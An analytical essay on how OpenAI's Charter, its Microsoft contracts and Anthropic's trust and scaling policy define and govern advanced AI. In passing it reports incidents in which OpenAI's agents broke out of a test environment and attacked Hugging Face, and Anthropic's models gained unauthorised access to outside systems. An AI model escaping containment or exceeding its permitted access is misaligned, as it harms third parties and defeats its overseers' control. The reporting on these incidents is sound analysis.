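"Highly autonomous" in the Charter could describe what a system is able to do or what people allow it to do. For example, a model might be able to run a company's accounts alone for months, while the company still requires a person to approve every payment. A developer could then argue that AGI had not arrived because it kept people in charge of each step. DeepMind's 2023 scheme avoided this ambiguity by rating autonomy separately from performance. The Charter's definition would also exclude a program that answered any question brilliantly but never acted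 by itself.

Another difficulty is that the Charter refers to "systems" in the plural and does not require any one of them to be general. A thousand specialised programs, each doing a single job such as reading X-rays or preparing tax returns, could together outperform people at most work, but few AI researchers would call the collection AGI.

"Outperform" means to do better than, so a machine exactly as good as people at everything would not qualify. The Charter does not specify whether to compare the machine with an average worker, an expert or the best person in the world, or whether to judge it on quality, speed or cost. A translation program that makes slightly more mistakes than a professional, at a hundredth of the price, outperforms the professional on cost but not on quality. Many professionals also now use AI themselves. Comparing a new model with people who use the previous model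 is a much higher standard than comparing it with people working alone, and that standard rises with every release.

Whether an AI system outperforms humans at "most" work can depend on whether work is measured by pay or by number of workers. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 60 do manual and caring jobs for $30,000 a year and 40 do office jobs for $80,000. An AI system learns to outperform all the office workers and none of the others. The office jobs account for $3.2 million of the $5 million in wages, so the system outperforms humans at 64% of work measured by pay, but only 40% measured by number of workers.

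The list of jobs also changes over time, and the Charter sets no date for the comparison. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, so fully autonomous farm machines could have met the definition for that economy even if they were useless in an office. If machines take over today's office work, its price will fall and people will move into other jobs. The machines might then outperform humans at most of the work people did in 2018, but not at most of the work people do by then.

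"Economically valuable work" most naturally means work that somebody pays for, which includes a nanny's childcare but not a parent's. A broader reading would count unpaid care and housework, because people would otherwise have to buy them. AGI would then probably arrive later, since much of that work is physical and personal. In some paid work, such as an athlete's or a priest's, the person is part of what the customer buys, and it's hard to see what outperforming a priest would involve.

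The Charter's definition does not require a system to understand anything, learn after training or have original ideas, except where paid work needs these abilities. General relativity had no commercial use in 1915, so a machine that could have discovered it would get almost no credit for that under the Charter, although Hassabis would regard it as strong evidence of AGI. A system could also meet Shane Legg's minimal standard but fail the Charter's because it could not do physical work such as plumbing.

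The definition of AGI also leaves out danger. The *Update* recounts how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. People could see the risk without settling whether the agents could do most paid work. The Charter acknowledges that AI will have "broad societal impact before AGI", but its stop-and-assist clause depends only on AGI.

### The promise to stop competing

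The clause applies when another "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" project "comes close to building AGI before we do". The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" but states that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or specify who judges whether a project qualifies, so in practice OpenAI's directors would have to decide, perhaps on the basis of a rival's secret research. Assistance could mean money, computers, staff or a full merger, and the other laboratory would have to want it. Two leading companies that agreed to stop competing would also need to satisfy antitrust law.

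Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team and later co-founded Anthropic, helped draft the Charter and this clause, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of a New Yorker investigation. *OpenAI #16*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the magazine's account of the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. In that account, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to preserve it. In June, Amodei found that the contract would let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud.

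Amodei's figure looks too high, even if his account is accurate. OpenAI could have lent people and computers to another laboratory without merging with it. But the veto would have let an investor with a large financial interest in OpenAI's success block a merger, the most complete form of assistance.

The 2025 restructuring may have made the promise somewhat easier to keep. Under the memorandum, the directors of OpenAI's business must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". If a decision to stop competing counts as such an issue, the directors could not refuse to stop merely because stockholders would lose money.

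### Whether the promise applies in late 2026

Altman's forecasts support the view that the clause has been triggered. In January 2025 he predicted that somebody would probably develop AGI "during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. By late 2026 the end of that term was only slightly further away than the two years in the Charter's example. Legg, who works for a competitor, gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, which is a similar timeline. If OpenAI's leadership believes such forecasts, it should think at least one rival has a good chance of success in about two years.

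Anthropic is the obvious candidate for assistance because its chief executive, Amodei, helped write the clause. Murgia (2026) argues in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, a Financial Times commentary, that the race the Charter warned about has arrived, and blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a "race-like dynamic".

OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack suggests that it had too little time for adequate precautions. On 27 June its responders linked suspicious activity by agents to an evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. In September the company was asking for someone to slow the race (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Its Charter already includes one step it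 could take without waiting for anyone else.

The argument that the clause does not apply starts from the words "before we do". OpenAI is also at the frontier, and a rival equally close to AGI is not clearly ahead. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AGI arrives within two years, and that three equally advanced laboratories would reach it within months of each other. Each has nearly a 70% chance of success by the deadline, which satisfies the Charter's example, but only about a 23% chance of being first. The Charter seems to assume that a single project would pull ahead, and the clause gives no instruction for a near tie.

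The Charter's definition of AGI raises another objection. Because "work" in that definition includes manual jobs that machines are still far from mastering, a lab could be two years from meeting Legg's standard but much further from meeting OpenAI's.

OpenAI could also deny that its rivals are value-aligned. Its 2025 letter to California complained of for-profit companies "with no charitable commitment to developing AGI that benefits all of humanity", and gave Musk's xAI, Meta and Google as examples. The argument is less convincing against Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation like OpenAI's business, though no charity controls Anthropic. Anthropic's safety record also has flaws. The *Update* notes that its models, too, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after someone accidentally left them in an environment that was not isolated.

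A broader objection is that helping a rival could do harm. If OpenAI gave its computers and researchers to help Anthropic, one group would control a larger share of the most advanced AI, while Google and the Chinese laboratories would carry on. The Charter warns against concentrating power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that, from a commercial perspective, competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". That is a reasonable argument against merging the leading laboratories, but also against much of what OpenAI promised in 2018.

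Going by the Charter's wording, the case that OpenAI's commitment to assist a rival project has not been triggered is somewhat stronger, mainly because no rival has a clear lead. That case would weaken quickly if one pulled ahead. But the clause sets no deadline for OpenAI to assess its rivals and does not require it to publish the result, so even then the condition could be met without anyone outside OpenAI knowing whether its directors had considered it.

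*Not for Private Gain* asked in 2025 whether OpenAI regarded the other frontier companies as unaligned with its mission, and why. The campaign's *Update* of September 2026 asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment in its first annual report on the mission and describe its preparations for carrying it out. California's attorney general can ask the same questions privately, because the memorandum makes members of a nonprofit board committee available to his office twice a year.

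## 2019: capped profits and the first Microsoft contract

In its Charter, OpenAI predicted that it would need "substantial resources", and its leaders already had a rough idea of how much. Training an AI to play the video game Dota 2 had taken far more computing power than they expected. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Ilya Sutskever wrote that AGI "can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". Donations had fallen far short of that sum. In October 2019, three months after Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion, Sam Altman was still predicting a need for far more (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*).

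### How the cap worked

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners share the profits without managing it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were the limited partners. The nonprofit moved its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the partnership, according to the January 2026 court order in *Musk v. Altman* (FindLaw).

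OpenAI LP limited the returns each partner could receive, so OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company. The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. OpenAI (2019) capped their returns at 100 times their investment. It would negotiate each later cap separately and expected the multiples to fall. Any returns above the caps would belong to the nonprofit.

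An investor who put $10 million into the first round could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $400 million, or 40 times the investment, the investor would keep all of it. If the stake would have earned $5 billion without a cap, the investor would get $1 billion and the other $4 billion would be excess.

That excess did not necessarily go straight to the nonprofit. The court order states that the whole partnership had to reach a total profit cap before the nonprofit shared in the rest. OpenAI's representative testified that this cap was "north of $250 billion". If it were exactly $250 billion, the money would divide as follows.

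| Total profits paid out | To investors and employees | To the nonprofit | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $250 billion | $250 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $250 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $250 billion | $750 billion | 75% |
| $10 trillion | $250 billion | $9.75 trillion | 97.5% |

The nonprofit would get most of the money only if total payouts passed $500 billion. For comparison, GeekWire put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at just over $20 billion. OpenAI's March 2019 announcement gave the 100-fold cap on returns but not the $500 billion total.

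### Why AGI was the reason for a cap

If it succeeded, OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) reported OpenAI's view that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap. If OpenAI built a machine that could do most paid work, ordinary shares would give their holders a permanent claim on a large part of the world's income. The cap limited that claim to a fixed sum. The financial columnist Matt Levine, quoted by Willison, later imagined OpenAI's board saying "bye" to investors after sending them "a check for their capped return".

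The cap would cost investors very little if AGI never arrived. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, compared a return of 100 times the investment with the payoff from backing an exceptionally successful company early. Most start-up investors would be delighted with much less. OpenAI could therefore offer close to normal venture capital terms for every outcome except AGI, which was its goal.

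Altman used similar reasoning about his own pay in August 2018, when he told Elon Musk that he did not plan to take equity but might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building "something valuable" that was not AGI. In 2022 he told Musk that OpenAI "saw no alternative" to capped profits, because it needed so much capital and wanted a way to "give the AGI to humanity". Musk had supported one alternative, funding from Tesla, but this would have tied OpenAI to another company he ran.

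### The warning about money, and Amy Hood's reply

Altman's 2018 email came with a term sheet summarizing what OpenAI was offering investors. According to The Verge, a box at the top contained a warning that investors could lose their entire investment and should think of it "in the spirit of a donation", and that it would be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

Besides the usual warning that the business might fail, OpenAI warned investors that their returns might be of little use if it succeeded. The second warning had no contractual effect of its own, since nothing in the deal depended on whether a "post-AGI world" had arrived. It mattered more in law that OpenAI had no obligation to make a profit and could put all its cash back into research, and that the nonprofit's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit alone. These terms would have made it hard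 for an investor who received nothing to sue.

Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, called the capped-profit arrangement a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and thought it would be hard to present the investors as uninterested in returns.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other executives on 14 July 2019, about a week before the companies announced their deal. She said the cap was "actually larger than 90% of public companies", presumably comparing it with what those companies were worth. She was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", but that was "Sam's call", according to GeekWire.

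Hood was right that the cap would not limit anyone's returns at the profits a finance chief normally plans for. OpenAI could have agreed with her and still defended the cap, because it expected AGI to earn far more than any existing company. Whether the cap was altruistic depends mostly on how likely such profits were, and someone who thought AGI was very unlikely would have seen OpenAI as promising to give away money it would almost certainly never have.

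### What Microsoft bought

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their partnership on 22 July 2019. In their joint press release, Microsoft (2019) described a computing platform that OpenAI would use to "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence". Microsoft would invest $1 billion and had an option to invest another $1 billion. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said the investment was in cash. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that Altman said most of it would go on computing power.

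In return, Microsoft received rights to up to $20 billion of the partnership's profits. This capped its return at 20 times its investment, compared with the 100 times that OpenAI had offered its first investors. According to the court order on FindLaw, under a separate technology agreement Microsoft would build a supercomputer for OpenAI and become its exclusive supplier of cloud computing. Microsoft also got an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make the model open source.

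Brockman wrote that building a product was the most obvious way for OpenAI to cover its costs, but that it would mean "changing our focus" (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It could then raise money from its early models without promising AGI to anyone.

The profit cap limited Microsoft's return on its investment, but not the revenue it earned when OpenAI spent money on Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Hood expected Azure to bring in far more than the capped return if OpenAI succeeded. OpenAI planned to spend most of the $1 billion on computing, and Microsoft was to be its only supplier, so much of the cash would probably come back to Microsoft.

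### The AGI clause in the 2019 contract

The 36-page contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (Hayden Field, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026).

This is the Charter definition with "systems" changed to "a system", which usefully rules out a collection of specialised programs. The Charter's other ambiguities, such as what "most" means, remained, and a company's rights now depended on them.

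When OpenAI announced the deal, it described AGI quite differently from the contract. It said AGI would be able to master a field "to the world-expert level", and more fields than any one person could, like a combination of "Curie, Turing, and Bach". A machine that did most people's jobs slightly better than they did would meet the contract's definition but might fall far short of this one. Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted the announcement in a dispute, although a court would normally give more weight to the definition both companies had signed.

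Field's report covers only the definition. Later press accounts describe the clause's other terms as they stood just before October 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI had amended their agreement in 2021 and 2023, so some of those terms may not date from 2019.

In all of these accounts, OpenAI's board decided when AGI had arrived. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes the board's authority as "sole". The board probably had this authority in 2019 too, since the nonprofit's board controlled the partnership and no account mentions an outside judge before 2025.

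The accounts differ somewhat on what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI reached AGI. In Willison's summary, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become "null and void". TechRepublic reports that Microsoft would keep the models it already used but lose access to later ones. This version fits better with OpenAI's 2019 statement, because a model licensed as pre-AGI technology would not become AGI when a more capable one appeared.

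There is less evidence on whether the 2019 contract stopped Microsoft from building AGI itself. According to Lockwood, the October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently. Companies seldom write unnecessary permissions into contracts, so an earlier version probably restricted Microsoft, though an amendment may have added that restriction after 2019.

### A declaration in 2020

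In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's newest language model. Altman told Musk the following month that Microsoft had "a copy of GPT-3" to use in its own products, while OpenAI could still offer the public access to the model. GPT-3 wrote fluent text but did not outperform people at most paid work. Suppose that OpenAI had secretly trained a far better model by December 2020, and that its board had declared that model AGI.

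The board would first have had to apply the contract's definition, perhaps by comparing the model with workers in a wide range of jobs. Directors who held stakes in OpenAI LP probably could not have voted, because the March 2019 rules barred them from voting on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission. A decision to withhold OpenAI's best technology from its largest investor seems clearly to fall under that rule. If Microsoft disagreed with the result, it could have argued that the board had misread the definition or acted in bad faith.

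After the declaration, Microsoft would have kept GPT-3 but had no right to the new model. No published account suggests that a declaration would have cancelled Microsoft's right to up to $20 billion in profits, so Microsoft could still have made 20 times its investment from a system that it could not sell or put in its own software. It might also have earned fees for running that system, because OpenAI had described the Azure platform as one that "will scale to AGI".

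The board might not have needed to declare AGI in 2020 to keep the new model from Microsoft. Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that it would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. If he described the contract accurately, the board could have declined to license the model. The AGI clause would then have been a backstop, which became more important as later amendments gave Microsoft broader rights.

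OpenAI also had a financial reason not to declare AGI on doubtful grounds. In October 2020 Altman was considering another investment from Microsoft, and he told Musk that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars". If the board had called an ordinary model AGI to get out of the licence, OpenAI would have risked losing the money it needed to build AGI.

### Why both companies accepted the clause

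OpenAI had begun as an alternative to corporate control of AGI. The clause made the Microsoft deal easier to reconcile with that mission, because OpenAI could say that Microsoft was buying only pre-AGI technology. Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI was licensing some of this technology to fund its work on AGI.

Microsoft's reasons are less certain, since the clause does not come up in the internal emails that GeekWire quotes. In one of them, from June 2019, chief technology officer Kevin Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after comparing Google's ability to train AI models with Microsoft's. Nadella later testified that he and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches, while Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI.

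Microsoft needed better models within a few years and a demanding customer for Azure, and it could get both from the contract without owning AGI. Its executives also had little reason to think the clause would soon take effect. Early in 2018 Harry Shum, then head of AI research, had told colleagues that when he visited OpenAI a year earlier he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI".

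The two companies could agree on the AGI clause because OpenAI kept what it considered most important, and Microsoft gave up something it probably thought was distant and might never exist. The clause would have been much harder to negotiate if both had expected AGI within five years.

### Microsoft's veto over "Major Decisions"

Microsoft gained more immediate power as a limited partner. According to GeekWire, an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed "Major Decisions" that needed the limited partners' approval, including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much money they had contributed.

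Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, which implies the others had put in less than $180 million combined. AIChief's *Musk's Lawyers' Ill-Advised Attack on Microsoft's Decision Rights* summarises testimony by Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, that all the limited partners had decision rights. Microsoft therefore had no special formal privilege, but the other partners could neither approve a major decision without it nor block one it supported.

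Wetter also testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board. Brockman told Kahn that in 2019 Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it. The approval rights let Microsoft reject proposals, but not choose OpenAI's chief executive or direct its research. They were still a serious constraint on OpenAI, which was likely to need more money and a different structure.

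The veto also affected how OpenAI could carry out the Charter's stop-and-assist clause. In March 2019 OpenAI had announced that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if its investors got "reduced or zero payouts". A few months later, it needed Microsoft's agreement to merge with anyone. The memo supports Dario Amodei's account that he found a merger veto in the Microsoft contract that June, but it does not establish what Altman said to him about it.

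Microsoft could use its veto whether or not AGI existed. The veto covered mergers and changes to the company's structure, which lawyers can easily identify, while the AGI clause depended on a disputed definition. No published account suggests that declaring AGI would have ended these approval rights. OpenAI's board could have shut Microsoft out of AGI and still needed its consent to reorganise the company that owned the technology. In 2025 OpenAI needed that consent to turn its business into a public benefit corporation.

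OpenAI's need for money gave Microsoft further influence when they renegotiated. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make them "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The next month Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Its return was capped at six times the new investment, or up to $12 billion, in line with OpenAI's promise that the multiples would fall, but Microsoft gained broader rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology. The companies did not disclose this investment until January 2023.

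## Anthropic from 2021: advanced AI, a trust and capability thresholds

The team that founded Anthropic had led the training of GPT-3, the model that OpenAI licensed to Microsoft in 2020. Dario Amodei, who had objected to Microsoft's veto over OpenAI's mergers, ran the new company with his sister Daniela. They announced it on 28 May 2021 without mentioning AGI. The company had raised $124 million for research on large AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust" (Anthropic, 2021), meaning that people should be able to direct them, understand how they work and rely on them in unfamiliar conditions.

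Amodei promised "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". In this wording, generality is a matter of degree, so Anthropic could get closer to its goal with every model without ever having to announce that it had reached it. One of Anthropic's investors was Dustin Moskovitz, whom Sam Altman had proposed in 2015 as one of five people to decide how OpenAI's AGI should serve the world.

### What Anthropic wrote instead

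As a public benefit corporation (PBC), Anthropic must name a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it chose developing and maintaining "advanced AI" responsibly, for the good of humanity in the long term. This purpose concerns how Anthropic behaves, and it applies to a weak model as much as to a superhuman one. OpenAI's purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, is far more ambitious, but people can dispute whether a given system is AGI.

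Anthropic describes its mission more broadly in its publicity than in its certificate. When it later announced a new trustee, it gave the mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI", which would include AI built by other companies, over which Anthropic has little control.

"Transformative AI" is also the main term in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The founders believed that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and could begin within a decade. They thought AI might soon equal or exceed people "at most intellectual tasks", which is close to many definitions of AGI. They also admitted that this whole view might be "completely wrongheaded".

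In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good AI could do, Amodei called AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He also disliked hearing the heads of AI companies talk about a post-AGI world as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He preferred the term "powerful AI", by which he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could use a computer as a remote worker does and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. Its owner could run millions of copies, and Amodei summed up the result as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

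This is more specific than the Charter definition in some respects. It names the people to compare the system with, and it settles the question of physical work by requiring only that the system can control machines through a computer. But "most relevant fields" is no clearer than "most economically valuable work", and winning a Nobel Prize is not a practical test for a machine. Amodei's expectations were no more modest under the new term. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and called the transition "both turbulent and inevitable".

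| Term | Where it appears | Meaning | Use as a contractual trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI systems | 2021 launch | Able to do more kinds of task | None, because generality has no threshold |
| Advanced AI | Certificate of incorporation | Undefined | None, because the purpose always applies |
| Transformative AI | 2023 essay and descriptions of the mission | AI with effects like those of the Industrial Revolution | Poor, because people could confirm it only afterwards |
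| Powerful AI | Amodei's essays | Better than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Possible, if a contract named someone to judge it |

These terms describe the future in much the same way as AGI does, and they gave staff and investors a reason to think that Anthropic's research mattered enormously. But none of them could have replaced AGI in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI without much extra drafting. Anthropic put its binding arrangements in its share structure and its safety policy instead.

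### A stockholder with no financial interest

Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic thought this gave directors too little reason to protect the public, so it created another kind of stockholder, as it explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

The Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The Trust is a purpose trust, which means it exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit named people. It has the same aim as Anthropic.

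Anthropic gave the Trust its power in stages. The investment documents of 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. That year, Anthropic amended its certificate to create Class T stock, which only the Trust can hold. The number of directors the Trust could elect then grew as certain dates passed and the company raised more money, and had to reach a majority of the board within four years. When Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 10 November for its share sale, the Trust could generally elect and remove a majority of the directors.

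The Class T stock carries no right to dividends and no vote on most other matters. The trustees must receive notice of some major corporate actions, but they cannot forbid Anthropic to train or release a model. If executives planned a release that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees would first have to persuade the directors. If that failed, they could replace the directors they had elected, and the new majority could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This would take longer than a veto, although directors might listen to the trustees who elected them without having to be replaced. Anthropic designed the Trust mainly for "extreme events" and did not expect it to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

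### Doubts about the Trust

Most changes to the Trust require the trustees to agree with either the board or the other stockholders, but "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic justified these provisions by saying that the Trust was an experiment and that such experiments rarely succeed at the first attempt. The required supermajorities rise as the Trust gains power. Anthropic's announcement did not give the percentages, so readers could not judge how hard an override would be.

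The share sale made it clearer who could override the Trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, described a single Class F share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. The founders keep these votes even if they give away nearly all their other shares. If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public stockholders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

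Anthropic also created Class E stock for its employees, with votes on "certain limited matters". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Outside investors would apparently have no say in that decision.

The Trust exists for occasions when people with a stake in the company might judge its risks badly, and it gives much less protection on those occasions because the same people can overrule it. The founders and employees own a great deal of stock, though they presumably care more about the mission than a typical investor does. Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, could not use an override to remove a Trust that was costing them money, because they hold mainly Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one.

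Another doubt is whether the trustees have enough expertise in AI safety. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its first members included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the four serving trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They are independent and eminent and hardly need Anthropic's approval, but none of them made their name in AI safety. Shah was the only one left from 2023, and Bernanke and Stubbs had joined within the previous five months. They could find it hard to contradict founders who had been running the company since 2021.

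*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, argues that Anthropic's governance is unlikely to hold up under pressure. Nobody can check this prediction until the trustees and founders publicly disagree over a decision with a lot of money at stake. For now, the structure guarantees that someone without shares can change most of the board, as long as the founders and employees tolerate it.

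### Safety duties without an AGI declaration

In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to make public commitments to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It did so that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out a series of AI Safety Levels loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Each level linked particular dangerous abilities to safeguards that Anthropic had to have in place before going further.

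For example, a model might reach a threshold because it could substantially help people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. Anthropic would then have to guard the model better against theft and block dangerous requests, whether or not the model could also do accounts, write novels or run a business. An AGI clause would not apply to such a model until somebody declared it generally intelligent, and the model might never qualify.

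Anthropic also designed the policy to deal with uncertain test results. Before giving a model the lower level of protection, it had to establish that the model was unlikely to have reached the next threshold. In May 2025 it applied its third level of safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not determined that it did. The policy therefore puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, whereas an AGI declaration requires showing that a model is advanced.

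The policy's weakness was that the people who decided whether a model had reached a threshold had a reason to say it hadn't. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic's chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and crossing a threshold brought them only costs and delays. OpenAI's board, by contrast, had something to gain from declaring AGI, because Microsoft would lose access to later models.

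One of the thresholds concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Earlier versions of the policy expressed this as a growth rate in effective training compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. The threshold was two years of such growth in one year, observed or projected, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to a 1,000-fold increase.

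This threshold became important during the share sale. Anthropic warned investors on 2 November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It based the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models.

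A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result, but it is probably the better trigger for this kind of risk, because a company that waits for proof that AI is speeding up its own development may have little time left to prepare. The prospectus also helped make the threshold public. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, but investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the company's lawyers had good reason to disclose what executives expected. Meeting the threshold does not change any company's rights to technology.

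### The promise to pause

Under the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be no safer.

That reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have reasoned the same way then. A promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, so a company that withdraws it because rivals are moving quickly does so in the very situation the promise was for. But if Anthropic was never going to keep the promise, leaving it in place would have given the public false comfort. After the change, reaching a threshold could still mean extra safety work, but Anthropic no longer had to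 pause if that work was unfinished.

Anthropic has instead called for an agreement among the leading companies. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in June that the company wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company but would not slow down on its own. This approach differs from OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, which promised that one competitor would drop out of the race.

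### What the prospectus tells investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. On the cover, Anthropic repeats its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly, and in both the filing and the later amendment it warns investors of a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". The shares began trading on 19 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, put the proceeds of the share offering, the largest on record, at more than $81 billion and the company's initial value at $1.5 trillion.

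In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the public benefit purpose might lead some investors to discount the stock. A valuation of that size shows little sign of a large discount. Investors may have believed Anthropic's argument that safety and commercial success usually go together, or doubted that the purpose would ever cost them much.

Listing the shares made the purpose somewhat easier to enforce. Suing an unlisted PBC's directors over the public benefit requires a 2% stake, which would be worth $30 billion at Anthropic's valuation. After the listing, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Public stockholders still could not expect to win a vote, since the founders' share carries more votes than all of theirs combined.

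Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic never capped its investors' returns. Its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and the company has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders own about 10% of the company, so the pledges and the fund together come to roughly 13% of it. OpenAI's original cap would have given its nonprofit nothing at first but most of the profits from an extremely valuable AGI. Anthropic's arrangement gives charity a smaller share, but at any level of success.

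The filing's risk factors include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg noted. Mowshowitz complained that existential risk appears only briefly, and that Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company while claiming an enormous mission. By his account, the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. The prospectus therefore presents recursive self-improvement, which the scaling policy treats as a danger, as a commercial necessity.

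Reports on Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google do not describe anything like Microsoft's AGI clause. The nearest thing is in *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of the company's finances by the investment site Augment. It puts Amazon's commitment at up to $33 billion, "including milestone-gated tranches", which means Amazon pays some of the money only after Anthropic reaches agreed goals. Augment does not identify the goals. They could be technical, but targets for sales or spending on Amazon's cloud would be more usual and much easier to verify.

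Anthropic's spending shows its dependence on suppliers more clearly. According to Rijo, it had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing, including $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, so Anthropic may be able to afford the commitments, but only if growth continues, and a long pause would be very hard to pay for.

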